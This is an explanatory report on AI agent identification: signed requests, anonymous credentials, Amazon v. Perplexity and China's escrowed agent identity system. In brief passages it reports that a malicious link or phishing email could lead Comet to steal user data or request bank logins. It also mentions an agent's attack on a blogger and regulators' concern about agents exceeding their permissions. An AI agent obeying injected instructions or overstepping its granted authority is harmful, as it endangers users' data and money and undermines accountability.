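This protection depends on how many agents the anchor has endorsed. If it has endorsed only two, the marketplace has a good chance of guessing which one is visiting. The marketplace may also recognize an agent by its network address or unusual behavior. A dishonest anchor could make each agent distinguishable by signing its endorsement with a different key.

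Rescorla and Barnes call their design a work in progress that has had little security analysis. They also noticed that the existing component for calculating the number in step 2 seemed to leave out the site's name, an omission that might prevent an agent from using one endorsement at several sites.

### Lending, tracing and revocation

A credential proves that an agent has some secret data, but the agent's operator could give that data to another agent. Lending does limited damage to a rate limit because the borrower uses up the lender's credits. However, if one agent needs only the bicycle marketplace and another needs only a travel site, they can swap unused allowances and each make twice as many requests as intended. Lending is more serious when the credential certifies something about its holder, such as that a licensed company runs the agent. An operator may not need to borrow at all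 if an anchor's registration is cheap enough to repeat many times.

Anonymity also prevents sites from listing individual agents to admit or block, and from auditing what an agent did. It makes some attacks harder to notice, such as trying stolen passwords on many accounts. Unlike with identity escrow, nobody holds a record that links a visit to an operator.

If someone steals an operator's Web Bot Auth key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its key file, but sites may keep accepting the stolen key until they refresh their stored copies. Meunier and Major give an example key file that sites may store for a day, and they provide no way for an operator to warn sites sooner.

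Sites can't cancel ordinary Privacy Pass tokens, but with the marketplace's type of credential they can refuse to issue a replacement. The marketplace has to decide from a single request, though, because it can't see what else the agent has done. Cloudflare suggests deducting more credits for suspicious requests, so that an agent that keeps making them runs out sooner.

Several sites could also share one system of credentials. Mozilla argues that good behavior at one site would then improve an agent's access to the others, and bad behavior would reduce it. But an agent that one site wrongly suspected could lose access to all of them.

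### Standards and adoption in late 2026

The IETF set up its Web Bot Auth group in October 2025 to cover search engines' crawlers, AI agents that visit websites for users, and other automated visitors. The group's charter excludes identifying the users, tracking reputations, and handling direct traffic between agents. It set a deadline of April 2026 for submitting finished specifications, but the group's first official draft of the signing scheme is dated 1 September.

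Disagreement over the purpose of the work probably contributed to the delay. According to the IETF's minutes from November 2025, several engineers asked the group to define the problem before choosing a solution. One of the chairs acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter. Anonymous methods have since received more attention. The IETF's agenda for July 2026 allotted 40 minutes to signed requests and another 40 to the proposal by Rescorla and Barnes.

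In November 2026, engineers at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco, discussed how to identify agents and trace what they do. Flanagan reports that one difficulty was deciding what a website needs to know about a subagent. The website may need to know that the subagent has permission to act, but not who gave that permission. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft by individual engineers, proposes that each agent in a chain should be able to pass on no more authority than it has. If Alice lets her agent spend $100, the agent could let a subagent spend $30 but not $150, and a shop could check this for itself.

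The meeting also included a session on tracing, called AUDIT. Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) had proposed work on recording who started an action, on whose authority, and how the permissions changed along the way. The IETF had declined Kühlewind's request for a session in July. A related draft, IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), is meant to let investigators reconstruct everything from the user's original intent to the final action. This would help with attribution but also create the kind of record that worries Flanagan.

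Some large companies, including OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent and Meta with Muse, have started to sign their agents' requests. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Muse began signing a few of its requests around 12 October, without an announcement. Reliable figures for the share of agents' requests that are signed are hard to find. In *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, Rijo (2026) puts automated traffic at 57.4% of web requests, but this counts all automated visitors, whether or not they sign. Meunier and Major write only that most web requests are unsigned.

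### Who decides which agents to admit

Critics fear that a few infrastructure companies will decide which agents can use the web. Cloudflare is the obvious candidate. It already filters visitors for many websites, and its engineers helped write the signing scheme with an engineer from Google. Cloudflare engineers also worked with an Amazon engineer on Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier's *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2026), which would have agents publish their purpose and how many requests they expect to make.

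At the November 2025 meeting, Daniel Gillmor warned that the main effect of Web Bot Auth could be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper expected commercial operators to be fine and worried more about well-intentioned independent ones with little money. Gillmor also imagined an agent from Consumer Reports, which tests products for shoppers, checking what price a shop offers an anonymous customer. If the agent has to identify itself, the shop can show it a different price.

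Supporters reply that the technology doesn't require a gatekeeper. Anyone with a web address can publish a key without asking Cloudflare or joining a central register. Mozilla makes a similar argument for anonymous credentials. Each website would choose who manages its credentials, and that manager would choose which anchors to trust, so a new anchor would not need a dominant company's approval. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) quotes Cloudflare's test of whether anyone could still build their own browser or device and use it on the web. If not, Cloudflare wrote, "we should stop".

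The reply shows that a small operator could sign its requests, but websites might still refuse its agent. Many site owners will probably accept whatever list their security company provides. Mozilla acknowledges that websites may trust only established anchors, because a site that can't see which anchor vouched for a visitor can't tell which anchor is letting in abusers. It suggests software that would calculate an abuse score for each anchor without revealing individual visitors. Without something like this, a new anchor would struggle to earn trust.

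Some technical choices could also favor large companies. In the more efficient versions of the new credentials, the issuer and the website must share a private key, so a credential from Cloudflare would work only at sites that use Cloudflare. Apple's existing tokens depend on its control of users' devices. Mozilla warns that if websites widely relied on them, people would need expensive hardware from one of a few manufacturers to use the web.

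Rescorla and Barnes compare anchors to the certificate authorities that vouch for websites' keys. Millions of sites rely on far fewer authorities, which all have to meet the same requirements. A similar system could suit agents, since an operator would need only a few endorsements and each agent could hide among the many others endorsed by the same anchor. But someone with a thousand free endorsements could defeat a rate limit, whereas collecting free certificates does little harm. Anchors therefore have to make registration costly or difficult enough to prevent this, which could also keep out the independent operators that concern Cooper.

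Anonymous credentials would partly solve Gillmor's problem. The shop could not single out the Consumer Reports agent, but if the agent's anchor endorsed only agents, the shop could still show all of them a different price than people see. Mozilla's design would protect the agent better, because people and agents can use the same kind of credential, and it doesn't reveal to the site which anchor endorsed a visitor.

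## Amazon v. Perplexity: a shopping agent that did not announce itself

A signature helps a website recognise an agent only if the agent's developer provides one. Perplexity, an AI search company, refused to make its shopping agent recognisable to Amazon, and Amazon sued in November 2025. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that Perplexity had probably not broken the anti-hacking laws Amazon cited. The court did not decide whether agents must identify themselves, and Amazon has since turned to contract law.

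### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet, Perplexity's browser, runs on the user's computer and works much like Google Chrome, but it has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to order printer paper, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Comet then requests the next page from Amazon, as it would if the user had clicked the link.

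Amazon knows which customer is shopping, because Perplexity's Assistant works inside that customer's account. But it can't easily tell whether the customer or an AI is choosing what to buy. Perplexity could have shown that an AI was shopping by naming the Assistant in Comet's User-Agent string, but declined to. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that such a string would have let Amazon identify the Assistant and block it.

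### Amazon's demands

Amazon and Perplexity had already argued about agents in 2024. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) writes that Perplexity placed customers' orders that November through a few Amazon accounts it managed. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store unless the companies reached a deal.

In August 2025, Amazon noticed the Assistant operating in its store, using a browser that identified itself as Chrome. By Amazon's account, a Perplexity executive denied that Comet was an agent. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

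Kaba's letter, dated 31 October, demanded that Perplexity stop presenting Comet as Chrome, identify its agents, and respect Amazon's decisions about what agents may do in the store. Perplexity could have met the first two demands by changing a short piece of text, but the third made doing so risky because Amazon could then refuse the agent altogether. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reported that Perplexity publicly accused Amazon of "bullying". Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reported that Perplexity also argued that an agent inherits its user's permissions.

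Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025).

### The injunction and its reversal

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar Californian law. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026, Judge Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, barring the Assistant from Amazon's store. Chesney reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, traces this reasoning to *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 ruling that a platform can revoke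 an outside company's access even if users consent.

*Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) explains that the injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, suspended it in mid-March while considering Perplexity's appeal.

At a hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers, according to a news report on the investment site Stockopedia. In its ruling of 4 August, the court instead treated the user as the one who enters Amazon's computers.

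The court's reasoning depended on the word "access". The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" can mean a person or a company but not software. The court considered the Assistant a tool. The term could cover Perplexity, as a company, but on the evidence before the court its servers communicated only with the user's computer, and the user's browser contacted Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. It rejected the claim under Californian law for the same reason. The court was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to agents of this kind, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

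*Power Ventures* did not settle the case, because there the company's own systems had sent messages through Facebook. The judges also worried that if Perplexity was hacking Amazon, customers who used the Assistant might be guilty of helping. Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade them either. Amazon had argued that the Assistant made shopping worse, but according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the court answered that customers would blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it.

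### What the court left open

The court found only that Amazon was unlikely to win under two anti-hacking laws on the evidence so far. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms require agents to identify themselves, so Amazon can try to enforce that requirement under contract law.

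Such claims can succeed. Ropes & Gray cites LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that collected data from public profiles. hiQ won its appeal under the CFAA, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Amazon may find it harder to hold Perplexity to terms that Amazon's customers accepted. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in a comment on McCarthy's article where the ruling leaves those customers. Amazon could sue them or close their accounts, but a retailer has obvious reasons not to punish its own customers. A broad reading of the anti-hacking laws would also have affected journalists and researchers. The Knight First Amendment Institute had warned the court that they study platforms with automated tools that users allow into their accounts.

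The court also did not decide how the law applies to an agent that runs on a company's servers, which may contact Amazon directly rather than through the user's computer. The law firm Cooley notes in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* that direct contact, or closer control by the developer, could mean that the developer itself accesses the site. Developers therefore have a legal reason to run agents through users' own browsers. Websites have the most trouble telling these agents from people, so the ruling favors the design for which an identification signal would be most useful, but it does not require such a signal.

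Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with its own servers' activity, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If Amazon could prove that those servers had contacted its store directly, the ruling would lose its main factual basis.

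### Blocking as a cost of identification

Amazon's best argument for identification is security. Kaba cites reports that a single click on a malicious link could make Comet steal its user's data, and that Comet would follow an obvious phishing email to a fake site and ask the user for their bank login. If Amazon knew which sessions involved an agent, it could watch them more closely. Kaba also objects that Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords, payment details and shopping histories but disclaim responsibility for keeping them safe.

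Amazon also claims a right to choose whom it deals with. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Perplexity instead compares its agent to the customer, who already has permission to shop. Both comparisons partly fit, because the Assistant uses the customer's account and address, but another company's servers control what it does there.

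Perplexity thinks Amazon mainly wants to block a competitor. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity's appeal accused Amazon of promoting its own AI tools and wanting to "bombard" users with ads. In May 2026, Amazon announced that its AI assistant, Alexa for Shopping, would answer queries typed into its search bar, as *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported. Perplexity has a commercial interest too. If people get used to shopping through Comet, Perplexity will learn what they buy and influence which shop they buy it from.

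Amazon's treatment of another company's agent supports Perplexity's fear. ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to fetch live information for people's questions, identifies itself when it requests a page. In November 2025, Amazon blocked it in robots.txt, the file that lists which pages a website wants automated visitors to avoid (Modern Retail, 2025). eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* connects the block to Amazon's advertising revenue. The danger to customers' accounts doesn't readily explain it, since an agent can look up a price without logging in. The eMarketer article also notes that robots.txt isn't legally binding, so the rule mostly stops agents whose developers choose to obey it.

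An agent that doesn't identify itself can be blocked too. On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant Muse, which it accused of not identifying itself and of storing customers' login details. Amazon evidently had another way to recognise Muse. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse, and said the agent could use passwords without seeing them. About three weeks after the block began, Meta started signing a few of Muse's requests.

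Amazon would have a better case for requiring identification if it promised to admit agents that met published security standards.

### Hiding the customer instead of the agent

Comet concealed that an agent was shopping but not who the customer was. In *Private Again*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) consider an agent that does conceal the customer's identity. It shops through its own account, pays with a single-use card number and has the goods sent to a parcel locker, so the retailer receives an ordinary order with no real name, home address or purchase history.

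Mukherjee and Chang argue that the retailer then can't discriminate, because its software has no information to tell anonymous customers apart and so has to treat them alike. That information wouldn't have to include race for the software to treat racial groups differently, since a zip code or shopping history can serve as a proxy. The office supplier Staples, for example, once varied its online prices by customers' apparent location.

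The same anonymity would make discrimination hard to prove. Under US law, a woman who believes a shop charged her more because of her race usually needs to show that it treated a similar customer of another race better, but the shop's records would list only agents. If she instead argues that a neutral rule harms one racial group more than others, she needs to know how many of the shop's customers belong to each group, which the shop wouldn't know either. A court might even dismiss her case before she could request the shop's records, because her complaint didn't contain enough specific facts.

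The two halves of this argument partly cancel out, because if a retailer has nothing to discriminate by, there will be little deliberate discrimination to prove. The loss of proof matters more when the anonymity is incomplete. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that a delivery address, payment data or technical details of the customer's device could identify the customer. The agent's questions could also reveal the customer's spending limit, as in Alavi and Nozari's headphone experiments. A retailer could use this information to charge anonymous customers different prices, and its records would not show whether one racial group was paying more.

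Neutral rules could also do harm that doesn't show in the retailer's records. For example, a surcharge on deliveries to parcel lockers would apply equally to every agent, but groups whose members rely on lockers would pay more.

Some proof of discrimination would probably remain even if agents were anonymous, however. Customers know who they are, and they could keep their agents' records of prices and refusals. A civil rights group could collect these records from volunteers. It could also send a shop pairs of test agents that differed only in the neighborhood of their delivery address, then compare the prices. Mukherjee and Chang suggest, when discussing fraud, that companies that provide agents could keep records that only a judge could release. This form of identity escrow could also provide evidence in discrimination cases.

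The protection would probably reach wealthy and technically skilled people first, while retailers could keep profiling everyone else. Mukherjee and Chang therefore propose that governments provide or subsidise private agents, or that large platforms offer them for free.

None of this is a strong argument for Comet's silence. Amazon already knows whose account the Assistant is using, so users would lose no anonymity if the Assistant announced itself. The kind of agent Mukherjee and Chang describe could also reveal that it is an AI without naming its principal, but retailers could then refuse it. Mukherjee and Chang compare such a ban to the laws that made free Black Americans carry papers before the Civil War. The comparison is strained, because a customer whose agent is refused can still shop without it, whereas a person without papers could be jailed or sold. They are more convincing on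 the narrower point that by turning away private agents, a retailer forces customers back to a channel where it can profile them.

### Duties for platforms as well as agents

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, would require agents to identify themselves and their principals, but would limit what platforms may do with that information. They start from the idea that people who are entitled to use a website should normally be able to send an agent. Platforms would have to disclose which agents they admit or block and why. They could restrict agents only to address a concrete risk, using the least restrictive means that works.

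Agents would not always have to name their principals. If a person could visit a site anonymously, for instance to compare prices without logging in, the agent would by default show only that someone had authorised it. Engineers working on signed web requests are already developing credentials that could do this. Sites could still recognise such an agent as an agent, unlike the one in *Private Again*, so it would rely on the limits on blocking for access.

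Pattison and colleagues would let platforms restrict agents because of fraud, heavy traffic, risks to other people's privacy or illegal conduct. Support groups and other communities meant for humans could sometimes keep agents out. Neither protecting a platform from competition nor speculation about what might go wrong would be a valid reason. Pattison and colleagues doubt that lost advertising revenue would justify restrictions either, since people may legally use ad blockers.

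Under these rules, Perplexity would have to identify the Assistant, and Amazon would have to justify blocking it. The reported security flaws in Comet might justify some restrictions, but Amazon might have to try a milder measure first, such as asking customers to confirm each purchase themselves. Its complaint that Comet doesn't offer to add products to an existing delivery would be a much weaker reason, because customers can decide whether they care.

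An AI agent's developer may gain something when a user delegates a task to the agent, which qualifies one part of the case for delegation. Pattison and colleagues argue that platforms may stop customers from lending their accounts to friends, who might otherwise have paid for their own, but that an AI agent gains nothing for itself. Perplexity's servers, however, receive screenshots of the pages the Assistant visits. Pattison and colleagues would forbid an agent to collect training data while running its user's errands, but a platform would have trouble checking what happened to the screenshots.

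Requiring Amazon to disclose its blocking would have changed little by itself in this dispute, because Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were unwelcome and showed Muse's users a popup. Pattison and colleagues suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, could treat secret blocking as deceptive. A duty to justify blocks would matter more here, but it would probably need new legislation, because US antitrust law generally does not require companies to help their competitors. A draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, would create a right of access for agents.

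The duties on agents and platforms would have to begin together. If only agents had duties, Amazon could require the Assistant to announce itself and then refuse it. If only platforms had duties, Amazon would have to admit authorised agents without a reliable way to tell them from programs that collect AI training data. Pattison and colleagues cite an estimate that, at their peak in 2025, those programs produced as much as 32 times the traffic of agents acting for users.

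## China's national agent identity system: two agencies each hold half the link

Pattison and colleagues want websites to accept agents that show only that someone has authorised them. Engineers in China have built a national system that would let agents do this. A website could check that a verified person or organisation is behind an agent, but the name would stay with the government. One agency would know the person and another the agent, so investigators would need information from both to link them. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes this form of identity escrow and calls it split-knowledge binding.

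### What China requires and what it only recommends

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning body) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued joint opinions on AI agents. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) cites privacy leaks and agents that exceed their permissions as reasons for the opinions. The opinions promote agents as well as restrain them, because the government also wants more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027.

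The opinions' provisions on identity are mostly exploratory. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the government is to "explore" platforms that register agents, manage their digital identities and list their capabilities. It will also look for ways to trace what agents do in important settings. The provisions on sensitive sectors are firmer. Regulators are to decide which uses to permit there and can require filing, testing and recalls. For office work and entertainment, the opinions rely mainly on companies to check themselves.

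In June, China's standards administration published GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven standards for how agents identify themselves, find one another and work together. One of them defines an identity code. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), a registration provider verifies an agent, gives it a unique code, and can later suspend or revoke its registration. Agents must authenticate each other before they interact. Officials had issued more than 2,000 codes by late July, according to state broadcaster 央视新闻's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026).

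Companies don't have to follow these standards yet, because "GB/Z" marks a guidance document. But the standards administration plans to make the identity code compulsory after pilot tests, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), a bulletin for European businesses. The administration has also approved drafting a compulsory standard on the basic security of agents that serve the public, as 人民邮电报's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) reported in July.

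The industry ministry's November proposal to give every new robot a unique code is an example of how a voluntary code can become compulsory. The technology site IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码”* (2026) notes that the standard behind the code is formally voluntary but becomes binding in practice once a regulation refers to it.

He et al. don't mention the GB/Z codes, so it is unclear whether their system will use them. Registering an agent with their system is voluntary under current law, but they acknowledge that pressure to register will grow as more services require proof of registration.

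### Registering an agent

The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, checks people's identities through a national online ID service that officials describe as voluntary. The Paypers' *China launches cyber ID system despite privacy concerns* reports that 67 platforms supported the service at launch and that some social media users suspected it would make monitoring easier. The State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under the planning commission, keeps the records on agents. A third body, the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), gives each agent a public address that resembles an email address.

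Suppose that Li, who sells bicycle parts from home, wants an agent to buy stock. Registration and use would work as follows:

1. Li opens SIC's app, which sends her to the police ministry's ID service. The ministry checks her identity, partly by scanning her face. It tells SIC only that she is a real person and gives it a pairwise reference, a number that stands for Li. SIC always gets the same number for her, but any other organisation would get a different one.
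2. SIC issues Li a digital identifier. On her own computer, she installs SIC's connector, the software through which her agent will use the system.
3. The agent creates a pair of keys and registers the public key with SIC, which signs a credential that ties the key to Li's identifier. Li repeats this step for each new agent, but not the face scan.
4. When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it uses the credential to generate a new proof for that call. The service learns that the agent has a verified principal, but not who it is. It keeps the proof in case of a later dispute.

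If SIC revokes the credential, services that check these proofs will reject the agent's next call. Revocation takes effect faster than under Web Bot Auth, where a website may keep accepting a stolen key until it refreshes its stored copy.

If a wholesaler later complains that Li's agent paid with stolen card numbers, it can give investigators the stored proof. The investigators compel SIC to hand over the agent's pairwise reference, then compel the ministry to say whose it is. SIC doesn't learn Li's name, and the ministry doesn't learn which agent they are asking about.

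| Step | Police ministry learns | SIC learns | Wholesaler learns | Investigators learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Li's name and her reference | The reference, but no name | Nothing | Nothing |
| Linking the agent | Nothing | Which agent goes with the reference | Nothing | Nothing |
| Each call | Nothing | Nothing, unless the connector reports calls | That this agent called and has a verified principal | Nothing |
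| Tracing | That someone asked about Li's reference | That someone asked about this agent | Nothing | That the agent is Li's |

In the published design, the services keep the records of calls. But SIC supplies the connector, and He and colleagues say the system can't be open-sourced or independently reproduced. Users would have to trust that the connector doesn't also report their agents' calls to SIC.

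A company registers in much the same way, except that the national business register takes the place of the police ministry. Companies lose less privacy because most of their registration details are already public.

All four authors have an interest in the system. Yifan He runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. The others work for SIC, CNNIC and the body that manages the business register. Yifan He told Ozelli in an interview, *Chinese blockchain and crypto trends to watch with Yifan He*, that Red Date was setting up identity infrastructure for agents in China and Hong Kong. The paper discloses these interests and is unusually frank about the system's weaknesses, but no outsider has been able to confirm that the system works as described.

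### Whether a victim needs a name

He and colleagues compare four ways to hold agents accountable, which are watching what they do, letting them build a reputation, blocking harmful actions in advance, and tracing an action to a legally responsible person or organisation. They argue that only tracing gives victims of fraud, injury or broken contracts a legal remedy. Without it, the wholesaler might have nobody to sue, even with a perfect record of what the agent did.

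That is true of lawsuits, but victims can sometimes get their money back without suing. A bank may reverse a card payment, and the bond in Werbach's registration scheme could compensate someone whose attacker remains unknown. These remedies would probably be more useful for small losses, because the wholesaler can't ask SIC for Li's name itself and has to persuade the authorities to start a trace.

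The argument also conflicts with the paper's own warning about "function creep", in which officials gain a power for serious crimes and gradually use it for lesser matters. The paper gives civil disputes as an example of a lesser matter, but a broken contract usually leads to a civil dispute. If officials may trace agents only in serious criminal cases, the system offers no remedy to someone whose supplier's agent breaks a contract. But if they may trace agents in any contract dispute, ordinary commercial quarrels will regularly expose people's names. The paper doesn't say which cases should qualify.

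Tracing also works only if the agent left a proof. MJ Rathbun's operator could have left the agent unregistered, and the attack on Scott Shambaugh would then have left no proof unless the blog's host had demanded one.

### More detailed records reveal more behavior

He and colleagues use the term "accountability surface" for the set of actions that leave a record tied to an agent's identity. Suppose Li's agent connects to an online marketplace, asks for 40 prices, places an order and sends the seller a message with a false promise. One proof for the whole session would show only that the agent had connected. A proof for each call would show that it placed the order, and a signature on each message would show that it made the promise. But the marketplace would also have signed evidence of every price the agent asked about, which could reveal a lot about Li's business.

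The Chinese system uses a proof for each call to a service that requires one. Agents can also sign individual messages, but the paper leaves open whether they will do so routinely.

Li's agent has the same public identifier everywhere, which adds to the privacy problem created by the number of records. A marketplace, a wholesaler and a delivery company could combine their records of the agent. The identity system would not give them her name, but they might guess it from her address or what she buys.

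Unlike pairwise pseudonyms, a stable identifier lets services compare complaints about the same agent. He and colleagues defend it because it also lets others contact the agent. That is a good reason to give a stable identifier to an agent that takes orders from strangers, but an agent that only shops could use a different identifier at each shop while SIC kept the list of identifiers.

### Two agencies, one state

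The split protects Li well against companies, because a marketplace can't sell, leak or hand over a name it never had. The split also protects her against a dishonest employee or a hacker at one of the two agencies, who would find either names or agents but not which name belongs to which agent.

Half of the link can be useful without the other half, although He and colleagues call it useless. SIC's records show which agents belong to the same person. A thief who stole them and recognised Li from one agent's errands would also learn which other agents were hers. SIC could prevent this by using a separate reference for each agent, but revoking all of one person's agents at once would then be harder.

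The split gives much weaker protection against the state. He and colleagues state that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both agencies. The barrier between the agencies is institutional, not cryptographic, so software would not stop them from answering an improper request. If the law allowed it, they could match their records in bulk. The system does not notify people when investigators trace them.

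The split is probably weaker still because one of the two agencies is the police ministry, and law enforcement is among the authorities that may trace an agent. When the police investigate, their second request goes to their own ministry, so SIC may be the only outside body able to object.

He and colleagues argue that a trace at least leaves evidence at two agencies. Each agency can log its own part, but combining the logs into a full record of who was traced requires both halves of the link. If both agencies recorded the number of the legal order behind each request, an auditor could still check that every lookup at the ministry had a matching request at SIC, without seeing any names or agents. He and colleagues recommend an independent oversight body, expiry dates for tracing powers and published totals, but present these as reforms the system still needs.

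### Whom escrow suits

He and colleagues suggest choosing an identity system based on whom people have most reason to fear. If the main threat is companies that exploit personal data, escrow works well because it keeps names from those companies. If the main threat is the state, people should hold their own credentials. The choice can also change depending on how serious the legal consequences of the agents' actions are and whether courts effectively restrain the authority that does the tracing. Where courts don't restrain that authority, they advise "do not deploy escrow here."

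The paper does not assess whether China passes this test, on the grounds that doing so needs a legal analysis beyond its authors' expertise. But its case for the system depends on the answer. Until someone provides one, the paper can show that a state is able to build such a system, but not that China should use it.

A national system also has to serve people with different fears. Li may worry most about suppliers working out how much she is willing to pay, while a journalist whose agent contacts sources may worry most about the police. While registration is voluntary, the journalist can stay out unless the services the agent needs demand proof. Compulsory registration would remove that option, and He et al. accept that they would then have to reassess whether the system is appropriate.

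They also predict that the market for agents will split between countries where the rule of law is strong and those where it is weak. They argue that a country with strong courts must not trace an agent at the request of a country with weak ones unless the request passes the first country's legal process. Countries do not yet have an agreement to recognise one another's agent identities. A split may well happen, but it would be weak evidence for their theory, since trade rivalry or incompatible standards could also cause one.

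### Front men, sub-agents and bans

A criminal can get around the system by paying or forcing someone else to register. This front man needs to pass the face scan only once and can then link any number of agents. A trace would correctly lead to him, but he may know little and have no money to pay victims. He et al. expect a black market in verified accounts, as has happened with other real-name systems. Requiring a fresh identity check for anyone who links an unusual number of agents would make this more expensive, but it would also inconvenience honest businesses.

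Sub-agents are a problem even for honest users. If Li's agent starts three others that use the same connector, all four share one key, so their proofs look identical. If one malfunctions, neither the wholesaler nor SIC can tell which one it was, although this matters little for deciding whether Li is responsible, because all four are hers. The IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed would distinguish the four agents.

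Hiding the principal also makes it harder for businesses to protect themselves. A marketplace can ban an agent, but Li can link a new one and return without the marketplace knowing that the two have the same owner. SIC can cut off all of Li's agents at once without learning her name, but its procedures first require a formal request from an authorised government agency. He and colleagues call this power a "pseudonymous kill switch". They have not settled which agencies may use it or how Li could appeal.

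The face scan excludes people whom the software fails to recognise. Face recognition has made more errors with some demographic groups than others, so those groups may have more trouble registering. If many services require registration, people whom the scan wrongly rejects will be unable to use agents on those services.

### The European wallet

Under the EU's revised digital identity law, people keep their credentials in an official wallet and choose what to reveal each time. The EU designed the wallet for people and businesses, not for AI agents. He et al. see three problems with using such a system to hold agents accountable. Users can choose to reveal nothing, an agent that makes thousands of decisions can't keep asking for permission, and the wallet gives a court no built-in way to get a name from an unwilling user.

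The need to ask permission seems the easiest problem to solve, because Li could set rules in advance, such as "prove that I'm over 18, but never give my name". A more serious problem is that there is no way to find a user who doesn't want to be found. A shop that wants to be able to sue later must ask for the customer's name before the sale, and it could then leak or sell that name. Escrow avoids this by having someone other than the shop hold the name.

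The wallet also has a privacy weakness. EU law forbids a credential's issuer from tracking how people use it without their permission. But in the formats that the current technical framework relies on, the issuer's signature is the same each time the user shows the credential. If a shop shares what it received, the issuer can recognise the signature and identify the customer. The anonymous credentials that engineers have proposed for web requests would prevent this. This criticism of the wallet comes from the builders of a rival system, in which every agent's public identifier also stays the same.

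### Splitting a secret mathematically

Threshold cryptography divides a power among several parties so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to use it. In a simple example, three organisations share a secret number, 5. They use the line

y = 5 + 3x

which has the value 5 where x is 0. One organisation receives the value at x = 1, which is 8. The others receive the values at x = 2 and x = 3, which are 11 and 14. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the 5. A single organisation learns nothing, because lines through its point can cross x = 0 at any height. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic.

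The secret could be the key to an encrypted list of which agent belongs to whom. In more advanced versions, the organisations can work together to reveal a single name without ever putting the whole key in one place.

He and colleagues concede that a threshold system would resist abuse better than their own design. But they point out that many institutions would have to manage keys for years, and that a lawful trace would fail if too few of them were available. They chose the two-agency split because the police ministry's ID service could already return pairwise references, whereas a threshold system would have required the government to rebuild that service.

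Which organisations hold the shares probably matters more than the mathematics. If three ministries of the same government held them, that government could compel all three, just as it can compel SIC and the police ministry. The advantage of a threshold system is that a court, a privacy regulator and a group outside government could each hold a share without having to keep a database of names.

### The case against key escrow

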